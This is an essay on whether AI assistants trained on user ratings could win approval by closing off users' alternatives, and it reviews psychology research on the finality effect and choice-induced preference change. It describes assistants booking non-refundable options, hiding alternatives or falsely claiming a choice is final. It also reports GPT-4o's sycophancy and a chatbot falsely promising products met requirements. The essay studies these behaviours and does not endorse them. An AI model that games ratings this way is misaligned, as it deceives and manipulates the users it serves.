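# When AI systems can create user satisfaction by closing off alternatives

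## How closing off an alternative can raise a user's approval

An AI assistant is a program, usually built on a large language model, that answers people's questions and increasingly acts for them by writing code, ordering goods and booking travel. The companies that build assistants need to tell good behaviour from bad, and one easy way is to look at how users react. Approval here means anything a user says or signals about an outcome, such as clicking a thumbs-up, picking one of two answers, or reporting that a trip went well.

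Psychologists have reported that people often like an outcome more once they can no longer undo it. In *Decisions and Revisions*, Gilbert and Ebert (2002) found that photography students liked the print they had picked more if they could not exchange it. A review of this research, *Second Thoughts About Decision Reversibility* (2016), concluded that people are less satisfied with reversible decisions than with irreversible ones and regret them more, even though they generally expect the chance to reverse a decision to help. The finality effect is the increase in liking caused by an outcome being final, without any change in the outcome itself.

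If that effect is real, an assistant can earn a good rating either by getting the user a better outcome or by getting a somewhat worse one and making it final. A training process that favours whatever users rate highly would then favour finality as well as correct answers, even if nobody intended it to.

### Approval and benefit

A user's benefit is how much better off they are than they would be under the alternative. Developers collect approval because it usually tracks benefit, but users can approve of a model that doesn't benefit them. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an extra signal in the update's training. Some expert testers thought the updated model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it before launch seemed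 to like it, and OpenAI launched it. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI began a full rollback three days after the rollout was complete, so those early users seemed to approve of a model that the company soon judged to be bad for users. OpenAI thinks the clicks probably amplified the problem, but the update combined several changes, so the episode cannot show how much the clicks alone contributed.

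That case did not involve finality. Flattery changes the user's opinion directly, whereas closing off an alternative changes the user's situation, or what the user believes about it, which then changes the opinion. Closing off an alternative also raises a difficulty that flattery mostly doesn't, because someone who has come to love a worse hotel room really is content, and people disagree about whether that contentment is itself a benefit.

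### Approval before and after the outcome

A user who rates an assistant's advice on the spot is predicting how things will turn out. Ratings given after the user has seen what happened are called post-hoc approval, and they can differ a great deal from on-the-spot ratings.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured the gap between immediate and later satisfaction with 200 people in a simulated shop. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to question a chatbot to learn which products met it. Participants decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. A chatbot rewarded in training for immediate satisfaction scored 3.74 at first and 2.65 on the second rating. Its users also did badly by an objective measure, averaging −0.16 on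 a scale where −1 means buying something unsuitable, 0 means buying nothing and 1 means buying the cheapest suitable product. A second chatbot, rewarded in training for satisfaction after a simulated outcome, scored 3.69 and then 3.71, and its users averaged 0.43.

Liang and colleagues conclude that developers should collect feedback with the benefit of hindsight, because an assistant then gains nothing by raising false hopes. That seems right for misleading sales talk. But only a rating given after something has become final can contain a finality effect, so moving the judgement later may remove one distortion and introduce another. The shop experiment could not have detected this effect, because buyers gave their second rating while nothing was final, before they chose whether to keep or return the product.

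When a user's earlier and later selves disagree, it is unclear whose approval counts. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) raise this problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* with the example of a user whose assistant soothes her worries about health until she is content with a diet that would once have horrified her.

### Why finality might change an opinion

The best-known explanation is cognitive dissonance, a theory that the psychologist Leon Festinger put forward in 1957. Two thoughts are dissonant when, taken by themselves, one implies the opposite of the other, as with "I rented this flat" and "the other flat was quieter". On Festinger's account, dissonance is uncomfortable, and the discomfort drives people to reduce it, much as hunger drives them to eat. Almost any choice creates some dissonance, because the rejected option had good points and the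 chosen one has bad points. There is more of it when the choice matters and the rejected option was nearly as attractive. People can get rid of it by reversing the choice. If they don't, they can think better of what they chose and worse of what they rejected, or decide that the two were much alike. They change whichever thought is easier to change, so a tenant who cannot get out of a lease changes their opinion of the flat.

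Gilbert and Ebert likewise say that people faced with a disappointing outcome first try to change it, and start to see it more kindly only when that fails. In their example, an owner who is committed to a cramped sports car comes to enjoy its snugness, while a buyer who can still return it keeps checking whether it is too small. Coming to see a situation more favourably because it is fixed is called rationalization.

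Gilbert and Ebert point out, though, that dissonance theory could explain either an increase or a decrease in liking when a choice is final. People are less certain that a changeable outcome will last, which should weaken their urge to justify it. But someone who keeps a thing they were free to exchange has in effect chosen it twice, and a stronger sense of choice should strengthen that urge. The theory supplies a mechanism, but experiments are needed to determine the direction and size of the effect.

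### How approval enters training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three basic steps: train a language model that can follow a user's questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimize the language model against the reward model's scores. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an influential early version, in which about 40 hired contractors wrote sample answers and then ranked several outputs for the same prompt. The reward model learned to predict which output a contractor would prefer, and further training adjusted the language model to raise its score. In this procedure, people judge an output before anyone has acted on it, and the person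 judging is usually not the person who would live with the result. RLHF is now only one of the methods used after a model's initial training on text; another is rewarding answers that a computer can check.

Companies also collect signals from users, at varying times. Nie, Guan and colleagues (*CharacterFlywheel*, 2026), who worked on Meta's chat characters, recorded whether a user gave a thumbs-up and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes of a reply. Another Meta project, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), trained a model to attract the heart-shaped "Love" reaction and raised the number of these reactions by 28% in live tests. These signals come soon after a reply, when users are seldom stuck with anything.

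When an assistant does longer jobs, users judge something closer to the final outcome. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor trains its coding model on what users do after the model suggests an edit. That feedback now arrives within an hour. Jackson and colleagues expect it to become rarer and more informative as the model takes on longer tasks, because users will be judging a complete outcome. One measure they report is whether an edit persists in the user's code. An edit can persist because it is good, or because other work has come to depend on it and removing it would be a nuisance, and the measure alone does not distinguish these.

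### Four ways to close off an alternative

To close off an alternative is to make an option unavailable, or to make the user believe that it is. An outcome is reversible if the user can undo it at a cost they would accept, so reversibility comes in degrees. An assistant can reduce it in four ways:

- It can take an action that nobody can undo, such as paying for a non-refundable ticket or deleting the only copy of a file.
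- It can let a deadline pass, or leave an option unmentioned. The traveller finds on Thursday that free cancellation ended on Wednesday, or never hears about the other hotel.
- It can make reversal costly, for instance by booking a chain of trains and tours around one hotel so that changing the hotel means changing everything.
- It can say that something is final when it is not.

Different ways of closing off an alternative may not affect approval equally. A traveller who never heard of the other hotel has no rejected option to think worse of, so cognitive dissonance gives little reason to expect their attitude to change. It gives more reason to expect a change when the traveller knew about an option but missed the deadline for it.

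The ways of closing off an alternative also require different powers. Paying requires access to money, which some assistants now have. *Lola is Booking.com's new AI travel agent* (Dent, 2026) reports on an agent that can book trips, concert tickets and restaurants. The apps that the hotel groups Radisson and Motel 6 launched inside ChatGPT do not take payment, according to *Hotels are moving into ChatGPT, but not the payment* (Constantin, 2026), which also cites research by the consultancy Accenture in which only 9% of people wanted AI to buy for them. But an assistant with no access to money can still omit the refundable rate from its list, or wrongly state that a price is non-refundable.

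The easiest method would be falsely telling the user that a choice is final, since the assistant would not have to change anything in the world. Whether training would produce such claims is an open question, but it can produce other kinds of false statements. In one example from Liang and colleagues, a model that had been rewarded for immediate satisfaction during training assured a customer that two products had 8K resolution when neither did.

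### A worked example

A travel assistant might be able to book the same hotel room at a refundable or a non-refundable rate. The non-refundable rate is cheaper, but the traveller gives up the chance to cancel or switch to something better, and for this traveller that loss outweighs the saving. We measure the benefit of each booking against having no booking, leaving out contentment for now. The traveller rates the result later.

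| Booking | Benefit | Finality effect | Later rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refundable room | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Non-refundable room | 6 | 1.5 | 7.5 |

The refundable room serves the traveller better, and the non-refundable room gets the higher rating. Write *b* for the benefit of the reversible option, *b′* for the benefit of the final one and *f* for the finality effect. The final option wins on ratings when

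*b′* + *f* > *b*, that is, when *f* > *b* − *b′*.

Closing off the alternative earns a higher rating when the finality effect exceeds the benefit lost. In this example, the benefit lost is 1 and the finality effect is 1.5. If the finality effect were 0.8, the non-refundable room would score 6.8 and the better booking would be rated higher. These numbers are made up for illustration. The rule suggests looking for this problem where options are close in value, because even a small finality effect can reverse the ranking there, though the user then loses little each time.

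The timing of the rating also matters. Gilbert and Ebert found that people did not foresee that they would like a choice more if they could not change it. A traveller who rated the two bookings in advance would presumably give the refundable room a 7 and the non-refundable room a 6. An assistant that learned from those ratings would book the refundable room, whereas one that learned from the later ratings would book the non-refundable room.

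The example simplifies in several places. Once the stay is over, neither room is refundable, so the 1.5 points must come from the weeks before, when one traveller's choice was settled and the other was still comparing hotels. Gilbert and Ebert suggest that doubts from such a period can outlast it. The example also ignores reactance, which is wanting an option more because someone has threatened or removed it. A traveller who discovers that the assistant gave up the refund without asking may be angry, and the finality effect would raise the rating only if it outweighed that anger. Finally, the example doesn't count the traveller's feelings about the booking as part of its benefit. If the extra contentment is worth its full 1.5 points, the non-refundable room has a benefit of 7.5 and the ratings were right.

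### Four positions

Some argue that people come to like what they cannot undo, so an assistant could raise its ratings by making outcomes final. Critics of the evidence say people's liking changes less than the experiments suggest. Others hold that contentment is a benefit however it arises, so a traveller who is happier with a non-refundable room is better off with it. Still others believe an assistant should protect the user's ability to change course, even when the user would be more satisfied without it.

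People disagree about two questions of fact, whether finality raises approval and whether the experiments are sound, and about two questions of value, how much contentment is worth and whether to protect the ability to reverse a choice. Someone can therefore, for example, accept that finality makes people happier, count that happiness as a real benefit, and still want the assistant to book the refundable room.

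## The case that finality makes people like what they chose

To test whether finality itself raises approval, researchers need to give two groups the same choice and vary only whether they can undo it. A survey comparing owners of refundable and non-refundable things would not be enough, because someone who buys a non-refundable ticket may be surer of their plans to begin with. Psychologists have run several such experiments, and in most of them people liked what they chose more when they couldn't undo the choice. The best known are by Gilbert and Ebert, who also tested whether people anticipate this effect.

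### A print to keep and a print to give up

For their first study, Gilbert and Ebert offered Harvard undergraduates free photography lessons, and 64 took part. Each student shot 12 photographs of things that mattered to them at the university, made large prints of two, and rated on a 17-point scale how much they preferred one print to the other. The experimenter then asked for one of the prints, supposedly for the files of the project's headquarters in England. She told some students that the print was going out immediately and they could not change their minds. She told the rest that she would keep it in a desk drawer for a few days and phone before posting it in case they wanted to swap.

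Half the students took their print home and rated the pair again, on average about three and then eleven days after the darkroom session. By the third day, the preference for the kept print had grown more among students who could not swap than among those who could. A gap this large would occur about 3% of the time if the right to swap made no difference (p = .03). The effect, expressed as a correlation, was .45, where 0 is no relationship and 1 is a perfect one.

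By the eleventh day nobody could swap any more, and the gap was still nearly as large (r = .39), though it now just missed the usual cut-off for statistical significance (p = .06). This is a slight problem for the theory, because if people come to like whatever they cannot change, the students whose right to swap had lapsed should have started to catch up. Gilbert and Ebert suggest that lingering doubts from the days of comparison could explain why they did not, but the study did not test that.

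The analysis covers only 25 of the 32 students who lived with their print. One student had swapped, and six had returned the first questionnaire after the right to swap ran out. Excluding the student who swapped probably worked against the hypothesis, since that person had presumably come to like their first print less. Excluding the six late questionnaires is a bigger concern, because adding six answers to a group of 25 could easily move a p-value of .03 in either direction. The two groups' preferences also differed in strength by about half a standard deviation before the experimenter said anything about swapping. A gap that size could easily arise by chance in groups of about a dozen (p = .24), but unusually strong initial preferences tend to move back towards the average, which could account for some of the change.

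### Finding out afterwards that a choice is final

The students in the darkroom knew before choosing whether they could swap. Those who could not may have chosen more carefully, and so ended up with a print that suited them better. People seem to take less care when they can reverse a decision. *Decision reversals in sequential decision-making* describes a task in which people connected cities on a map with a limited budget for roads, and those who could undo a decision planned less thoroughly at first. If careful choosing explained the photography result, the students who could not swap would have picked better prints, and their extra approval would be deserved.

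Gilbert and Ebert designed a second experiment to rule this out. Sixty students each ranked nine art posters. The experimenter then said she happened to have spare copies of the two the student had ranked third and fourth, and offered one to take home. She waited until the student had picked one before saying whether the choice was final or the poster could be exchanged at any time in the next month. About half the students then wrote about the posters for 15 minutes and ranked all nine again.

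The chosen poster rose about 0.7 of a place on average in the rankings of the 14 students whose choice was final, with no reliable change among the 15 who could exchange it. The difference between the groups was only just significant (p = .05, r = .37). More careful choosing cannot explain this, because the students had already chosen when they learned whether they could exchange the poster. A statistical artifact common in studies of choice is also an unlikely explanation, because it should affect both groups equally.

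The experimenter's script is a weakness, though. She told the students whose choice was final, "I just want to check that you are sure about your choice". She told the others that people sometimes ask to swap and that it was absolutely no problem. So she prompted one group to reaffirm their choice and hinted to the other that second thoughts were normal. Either remark might have changed the rankings a little, regardless of whether the choice was final. A cleaner experiment would have asked both groups whether they were sure.

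Many of the students had only a slight preference between the two posters. Twelve of the 29 chose the one they had ranked fourth over the one they had ranked third. When options are this close, as in the hotel example, a modest finality effect could determine the rating. But these experiments provide little evidence about choices where one option is much worse, such as a building that turns out to have a leaking roof.

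Both experiments also measured relative liking, either how much someone preferred one print to another or where they ranked a poster among nine. A poster can rise in a ranking because its owner likes it more or because they like the one above it less. Rating an assistant four stars out of five is a different sort of judgement, and an effect on rankings may not carry over to star ratings at the same strength.

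### People do not seem to expect it

In both experiments the remaining students acted as forecasters. They made the same choice and were also told whether it was final, but then predicted how much they would like the items later. Being able to swap made no reliable difference to their predictions.

Gilbert and Ebert then described the poster experiment to 89 other students and asked which version they would rather be in. Of these students, 66.3% preferred the version with the right to exchange, and 84.3% thought the average student would prefer it. Most therefore chose the condition in which, judging by the earlier experiment, they would like their poster less.

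Gilbert and Ebert's explanation is that people overlook their own ability to make the best of things. They cite an earlier experiment in which participants received an unflattering assessment of their personality. It upset people less when it came from a computer than from a clinician, presumably because a machine's opinion is easier to dismiss. But people who only imagined getting the assessment expected to feel equally bad either way. They did not foresee that they would look for reasons to dismiss it. Similarly, someone who imagines owning a poster thinks about the poster and forgets that they will find ways to like it more.

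The forecasting evidence is weaker than it looks. Gilbert and Ebert analysed the predictions and the experiences separately, and found an effect in one group of about 30 people and none in another. Only a direct comparison could show that the groups differ. A preference for the exchangeable poster also doesn't prove that anyone was mistaken, because a student could foresee liking the poster slightly less and still think the right to exchange it was worth having. Gilbert and Ebert acknowledge that keeping a decision open can be wise when the chance of a terrible mistake is high, and that some people enjoy knowing they can change their minds.

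### Why an open choice might spoil an outcome

Gilbert and Ebert argue that people reinterpret only what they cannot change. People who find a date dull look for someone else to go out with, but people who find their spouse dull decide that he is good-hearted. Gilbert and Ebert quote Adam Smith, who wrote in 1759 that everyone sooner or later adapts to a permanent situation. They also cite experiments going back to the 1960s, including work published in 1984 by Dieter Frey and colleagues on how people re-evaluate the options after a decision, depending on whether it is reversible and how much time has passed. Time should matter on this account, because reinterpreting an outcome takes some effort. In the photography study, however, the gap between the groups was already there on the third day and did not grow by the eleventh.

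Later experiments, many of them by Lottie Bullens and her colleagues, examined what people think about after final and reversible decisions. In *Reversible decisions* (2013), they found that after a final choice, the good points of the chosen option and the bad points of the rejected one come to mind more readily. After a reversible choice, people tend to think more readily of the chosen option's flaws and the rejected option's attractions. The pattern for final choices is close to what dissonance theory predicts. The pattern for reversible choices suggests that they not only fail to trigger rationalization but may also direct attention towards the thoughts that make a choice less enjoyable.

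A decision also seems to stay on people's minds while they can still change it. In *Keeping one's options open* (2011), Bullens and colleagues report that ideas connected with a decision remain unusually easy to call to mind during that time. In a second experiment, people who had made a reversible decision had less working memory capacity (the ability to hold and use information over a few seconds) and felt more regret. The reduced capacity statistically accounted for the link between reversibility and regret.

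One result from the photography study fits poorly with this idea. Gilbert and Ebert asked students how much they had thought about their prints, and those who could swap gave almost the same answer as those who could not (5.45 and 5.25 on a nine-point scale). People may be poor judges of how much they have been thinking about something, and a working memory test does not rely on their judgment. Still, if people keep thinking about an open choice for days, one would expect them to notice at least some of it.

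*Decision Reversibility and Satisfaction* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2022) puts more weight on regret. In the study, 130 graduate students in Shanghai played a personnel executive and hired one of three candidates with similarly attractive CVs. Half could revise the decision before the end of the session. These students thought more about how much better another candidate would have been, and expected more regret. Their satisfaction fell over the session, while the satisfaction of students with a final decision rose. The statistical analysis is consistent with reversibility causing more "what if" thoughts, which increase expected regret and so lower satisfaction. But the experimenters varied only reversibility and measured the thoughts and regret with questionnaires, so growing unhappiness with a candidate may have caused some of the thoughts.

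There is some better evidence that the thoughts themselves lower satisfaction. Li and colleagues cite an experiment by Hafner, White and Handley, which found that reversible decisions led to more "what if" thinking and lower satisfaction among people who had little else on their minds. That makes sense if second-guessing takes effort.

All these accounts fail to separate two possibilities. Finality might make people happier with an outcome, or reversibility might make them less happy with it. In the poster experiment, ratings rose among students with a final choice and did not change among the others. In the hiring experiment, ratings changed in both groups, in opposite directions. Comparing final and reversible choices can't show how much each contributes without a neutral case, and it is hard to say what a choice that is neither final nor reversible would be. The distinction hardly matters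 for an assistant competing for ratings, since the final option has an advantage either way.

### How large the effect is

To compare experiments, psychologists often convert a result into a standardized difference, *d*, which is the gap between two group averages divided by the typical spread within a group. For two groups of about the same size, a correlation *r* converts as follows:

*d* = 2*r* / √(1 − *r*²)

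The photography result of .45 converts to a *d* of about 1.0, and the poster result of .37 converts to about 0.8. Both are large by the standards of psychology. But *d* here is relative to the spread of *changes* in people's ratings, so a large *d* can go with a modest shift. In the poster experiment, the shift was less than one place in a ranking of nine.

Both figures are probably too high. The groups were so small that a difference had to reach a *d* of roughly 0.8 to be statistically significant. If the true difference were 0.4, an experiment the size of the poster study would reach significance only about one time in six, and when it did, the reported difference would be at least roughly double the true one. Journals are more likely to publish significant results than null ones, so small published studies tend to overestimate differences. On its own, the poster result is compatible with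 a true difference anywhere from almost zero to about 1.5.

The hiring experiment was more than four times as large, which should make its results more reliable. Li and colleagues report a *d* of 1.68 for the fall in satisfaction after a reversible decision and 2.14 for the rise after a final one. Those numbers match a formula meant for comparing two separate groups. The more usual calculation for one group measured twice divides the average change by the spread of the changes, which gives about 0.84 and 1.06. Because the changes went in opposite directions, the gap between the groups is still about 1.9, roughly double what Gilbert and Ebert found.

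A single instruction accounted for about half of all the variation in how satisfied people said they were, which is hard to believe for an imaginary hire at an imaginary company. The students knew from the start whether their decision was final, so again, those who couldn't change it may have chosen more carefully. Between their two satisfaction ratings, the students spent ten minutes writing down their reasons and answered questions about whether someone else would have been better and whether they would regret not changing their decision. Those questions may have given the students who could still change their decision the doubts that the experiment was meant to measure. The study adds another result in the same direction, from a different country and a different kind of choice, but its estimate of the effect's size deserves little trust.

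### Where the effect may reverse

Some people seem to like their choices more when they can undo them. In 2015, the psychologist Rebecca Shiner repeated the poster experiment with a questionnaire that separated maximizers from satisficers, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *When Decisions Satisfy, and When They Upset*. Maximizers search extensively for the best option and agree with statements such as "I never settle for second best", while satisficers search less and accept something good enough. Maximizers were happier with their poster when they could change it, while satisficers were happier when the choice was final.

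In the notation of the hotel example, *f* would be positive for satisficers and negative for maximizers, so a maximizer might rate a room lower because it was non-refundable. The average effect in any experiment would then depend on the mix of satisficers and maximizers who took part. Shiner also asked a new group which version of the experiment they would prefer. Most chose the reversible one, especially the maximizers, which agrees with what Gilbert and Ebert found. But some of the most extreme maximizers wanted a final decision to cope with their anxiety about deciding.

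Another paper by Bullens and her colleagues, *How decision reversibility affects motivation* (2014), makes a reversal of this kind more plausible. In its five studies, reversible decisions made people focus relatively more on avoiding mistakes, and final ones relatively more on gains. One of the studies tested whether people feel better about an outcome when the type of decision suits their habitual outlook, and the results broadly supported this. A habitually cautious person might then be more comfortable with a decision they can revise. But detecting a difference between types of people takes a larger sample than detecting an average effect, and the split between maximizers and satisficers needs to be replicated before anyone relies heavily on it.

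Reversing a decision is also different from being able to reverse it. Science Norway, a research news site, reports a study in which people who changed their minds regretted it, even when things turned out well. The researcher, Kirkebøen, suggests that someone who switches has a definite abandoned option to brood over. In the photography and hiring studies, being able to switch made people less pleased with the outcome. Regret over switching cannot explain much of this finality effect, because only one student switched in the photography study, and only three of the 64 who could switch did so in the hiring study.

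### Replications and the Amsterdam inquiry

In 2016 Bullens and Frenk van Harreveld wrote in *Second Thoughts About Decision Reversibility* that research had "unequivocally" shown the effect. That was too strong, because Shiner's results for maximizers had suggested the opposite a year earlier, and Bullens had written in her 2013 thesis, *Having second thoughts*, that very few studies had looked at the consequences of reversibility.

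The results extend beyond posters and photographs. Li and colleagues cite an online dating experiment by D'Angelo and Toma, in which people were less satisfied with a partner they had selected if they could reverse the selection. The best reason to think the effect is real is that different teams have found results in the same direction with art, job candidates and possible dates. In all of these studies people picked the item themselves, so the studies show little about how people react when someone else picks for them and makes the choice final.

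The studies of mechanism need a further check because Jens Förster, who co-supervised Bullens's research and co-wrote three of the papers behind it, later came under investigation. In 2015 statisticians working for the University of Amsterdam reported strong evidence of "low veracity" in eight of his publications and unclear evidence in three more, according to Retraction Watch's *Yet another investigation casts doubt on Förster's findings* (2015). None of the eleven is by Bullens. Förster has denied manipulating data, and *Evidence can only strengthen a prior belief in low data veracity* (Liberman and Denzler, 2015), a reply by two of his co-authors, argues that the statistical method is biased towards guilt.

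A second inquiry did cover Bullens's work. Koopman, Oort and Klaassen (2017), in *Evaluating the Scientific Veracity of PhD Theses*, examined four theses that Förster had supervised, including hers. Her thesis contains the papers on working memory, on which features come to mind, and on motivation. They noted that she had collected all her data herself. Their summary reports no evidence of low veracity in her thesis, but their statistical methods did not apply to the designs she had used, so they could not determine whether her results were sound. The experiments by Gilbert and Ebert, Shiner, and Li and colleagues have no connection with Förster, so the case for the effect itself can stand without the Amsterdam papers, though the explanation of why it happens would be much weaker.

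A large preregistered replication, in which researchers publish their analysis plan before collecting data, would do more than any of this to settle how big the effect is, but none appears to exist. It would need about 100 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a true difference of 0.4. Gilbert and Ebert had 12 to 15 in each group.

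## The case that choice experiments overstate the change in liking

Few experiments have tested finality directly, and their results are believable partly because of a much larger literature on choosing. Since the 1950s, psychologists have reported that people like something more once they have chosen it. They usually explain that change by cognitive dissonance, which is also the best-known explanation for the finality effect, so a problem with the older evidence weakens the case for the finality effect too. In 2010 two researchers argued that the standard experiment would show a change in liking even if nobody's tastes had changed.

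### Brehm's experiment

The psychologist Jack Brehm published the original experiment in 1956. People rated several household appliances, chose one of two to keep, and then rated the appliances again. Ratings of the chosen appliance tended to rise, and ratings of the rejected one tended to fall. Psychologists call this procedure the free-choice paradigm. They measure the spreading of alternatives, which is the rise in the chosen item's rating plus the fall in the rejected item's. Someone who rates a toaster and a lamp at 6 each, picks the toaster, and then rates them 7 and 5.5 shows a spread of 1.5.

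Brehm found more spreading when people initially liked the two items about equally than when they clearly preferred one, as dissonance theory predicts. Later researchers repeated the experiment with art prints, jobs, holiday destinations and smells, and found positive spreading so regularly that some began asking who shows it. Four-year-olds, capuchin monkeys and people with amnesia all seemed to show it. The amnesia result suggested that people could justify a choice they did not remember making.

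### How fixed tastes can look like changed ones

In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, Chen and Risen start from three assumptions that few people would dispute: people's ratings reflect what they like, their choices do too, and ratings are imperfect measurements. Someone who gives a poster a 6 now may give it a 7 in ten minutes even though they like it no more than before.

Someone who gives two posters the same rating probably still likes one slightly more, and when asked to choose, they will usually pick that one. When they rate the posters again, the new ratings will, on average, reflect the preference that the first ratings missed, so the chosen poster goes up and the rejected one goes down. This would happen even if choosing had no effect on their tastes, because the choice only shows the researcher which poster to label "chosen".

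Suppose a person first rates both posters 6, but their true liking is 6.5 for one and 5.5 for the other. They choose the one they like better 80% of the time, and their second ratings match their true liking on average.

| Poster chosen | How often | Chosen poster | Rejected poster | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The better-liked one | 80% | 6 to 6.5 | 6 to 5.5 | +1 |
| The less-liked one | 20% | 6 to 5.5 | 6 to 6.5 | −1 |

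The expected spread is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. A researcher who compared that with zero would conclude that choosing had changed the person's taste, though their true liking was 6.5 and 5.5 throughout. More generally, if *g* is the true gap in liking and *q* is the chance of choosing the better-liked item, two items with equal first ratings will show an average spread of

*g* × (2*q* − 1).

The false spreading is zero only if the person likes the two items equally (*g* = 0) or chooses at random (*q* = ½). Careful choosers therefore show more of it than careless ones, which matters for the experiments on finality.

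The same reasoning can explain the result with children and monkeys without any change in liking. Egan, Santos and Bloom gave each participant a choice between two of three items the participant seemed to like equally, then a choice between the rejected item and the third. The children picked the rejected item only 37% of the time, and the researchers took anything under 50% as a sign that rejecting it had made it less attractive. But if a child picks an apple over a banana, and the third item is a cherry, only three orders of preference fit that choice: apple–banana–cherry, apple–cherry–banana and cherry–apple–banana. The banana beats the cherry in just one of them. So a child whose tastes never change should pick the banana about a third of the time, and 37% is close to that.

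Adding a comparison group doesn't necessarily help. Brehm and many others compared choosers with people who rated everything twice and never chose. Nobody knows what those people would have picked, so the researchers could only measure whether the gap between the item first rated higher and the other item had grown. To make the choosers comparable, they excluded anyone who had picked the lower-rated item, on average about a quarter of participants. Those people's second ratings were the most likely to narrow the gap. The comparison group still contains people like them, so the choosers show more spreading even if choosing has no effect on liking.

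### Spreading before the choice

Chen and Risen also tested their argument by having 80 University of Chicago students rank 15 art prints twice. Half of the students chose between their 7th- and 9th-ranked prints before the second ranking, as in Brehm's procedure. The other half made the same choice after the second ranking and did not know beforehand that they would. If spreading is a reaction to choosing, the students who chose after the second ranking should show none.

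The chosen and rejected prints moved apart almost as much among students who had not yet chosen (1.75 places) as among students who had (2.20 places). Chen and Risen also analysed the same data in Brehm's way. They excluded students who had already chosen and had picked their 9th-ranked print, then compared the rest of that group with everyone in the other group. This gave a statistically significant effect of choosing (p = .046), which a researcher using the traditional method would have published.

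One possible objection was that these students had little reason to justify any particular choice, because they had made a dozen and expected to receive only one of the posters they chose. In a follow-up, 100 students knew they would get the print they picked. The spread was 1.94 places after choosing and 0.94 before. The difference just missed statistical significance (p = .06), and about half of what would traditionally be counted as a change in taste existed before anyone chose.

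These experiments were too small to show that choosing does not change liking, although people sometimes cite them as evidence for that. The difference in the follow-up was about *d* = 0.38, and with 50 people in each group, a true difference of 0.4 would reach significance only about half the time. The experiments do show that the method of measurement produces a good part of traditional spreading. They also allow a simpler reading of the amnesia study, because students who haven't chosen yet have no memory of a choice either, and their rankings still spread.

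### Simulated participants

Researchers can't check whether a real person's tastes have stayed fixed, so Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, simulated participants instead. They gave each one a set of tastes that never changed, added random error to the ratings and choices, and ran a typical experiment 10,000 times. The chosen items were rated higher than the rejected ones.

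The simulation also reproduced finer patterns that psychologists had taken as signs of dissonance. Hard choices produced spreading, while easy ones produced almost none because the participant's pick was already predictable and so revealed little. Most of the spreading came from a drop in the rejected item's rating when both items were attractive, and from a rise in the chosen item's rating when both were unattractive. Dissonance theory predicts these patterns, but error alone can also produce them, since a very high first rating is often partly due to chance and the next rating will tend to be lower whatever the participant chooses.

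This is damaging because a theory usually gains credibility by predicting details that its rivals do not, and Brehm's finding about close choices had seemed to be such a detail. The original result does not distinguish the two explanations, but researchers can still test them by checking whether close choices produce extra spreading only when people choose *before* the second rating.

### An error in the proof

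To support their argument, Chen and Risen claimed to prove a theorem that, under their assumptions, people with fixed tastes will always show positive spreading on average. In 2015, Alós-Ferrer and Shi found in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm* that the theorem is false as stated.

Chen and Risen's mistake was to assume that if someone first rates one item two points above another, the second ratings will also differ by two points on average. A large gap in the first ratings is often partly error, so the next gap will tend to be smaller. In one of the reply's examples, true liking lies between 1 and 3 for one item and between 2 and 4 for the other, and no rating is ever off by more than a point. If somebody rates the items 0 and 5, their true liking must be 1 and 4, so the gap will shrink from five points to an average of three. The spread then averages −2 if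 they pick the better item and +2 if they pick the worse one. With an 80% chance of picking the better item, as before, the expected spread is −1.2, so here the artifact would hide a real change in taste.

The argument still holds when both items start with the same rating. Alós-Ferrer and Shi proved that fixed tastes always produce positive spreading in this case, provided that errors in the ratings and choices are independent, that people more often choose what they prefer, and that a tie in the ratings doesn't always mean equal liking. The two posters in the worked example were both rated 6, so its result of 0.6 still holds.

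The two economists conclude that the paradigm is flawed but that decades of results are still informative. They argue that fixed tastes could produce either positive or negative spreading when the initial ratings differ, so the consistently positive results suggest a real change in liking, unless negative results went unpublished. This seems too generous to the old experiments. Dissonance researchers deliberately choose pairs with close initial ratings, for which the artifact tends to be positive. Chen and Risen also measured the artifact directly, using prints two ranks apart, and found it positive in both of their experiments. Those measurements hold despite the error in the proof, but the error means that nobody can assume the artifact's size or even its direction without measuring it in the experiment at hand.

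### Choices that reveal nothing

If choice experiments overstate the change in liking because choices reveal existing tastes, one remedy is to use choices that cannot reveal them. Sharot, Velasquez and Dolan (2010), in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, asked 21 people to rate 80 holiday destinations by how happy they would be to spend next year's holiday there. They then told participants that pairs of destinations would flash up too briefly to see, and asked them to pick the one they preferred from each pair. In fact, the screen showed only strings of symbols, for two milliseconds. After each "choice", it showed two destinations, with a star above the one the person had supposedly picked.

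The selection was in effect random, but people's ratings of the destinations they believed they had picked went up, while their ratings of the others didn't change. In two further experiments with 39 people in total, a computer openly made the selection, and neither set of ratings changed. So it seems to matter that people think they made the choice, which makes this research harder to apply to an assistant that chooses for a user.

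The evidence is thin, though. The direct comparison between selected and rejected destinations in the first experiment was not statistically significant (p < .1), and the holidays were hypothetical. Sharot and colleagues acknowledge that decisions with real consequences might produce different results.

In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) showed forty people pairs of photographed faces and asked them to point to the one they found more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the card and asked them to explain their choice, but on some trials she used a card trick to give them the face they had rejected. Participants noticed only about a third of these swaps, counting those they reported afterwards. For the rest, they gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

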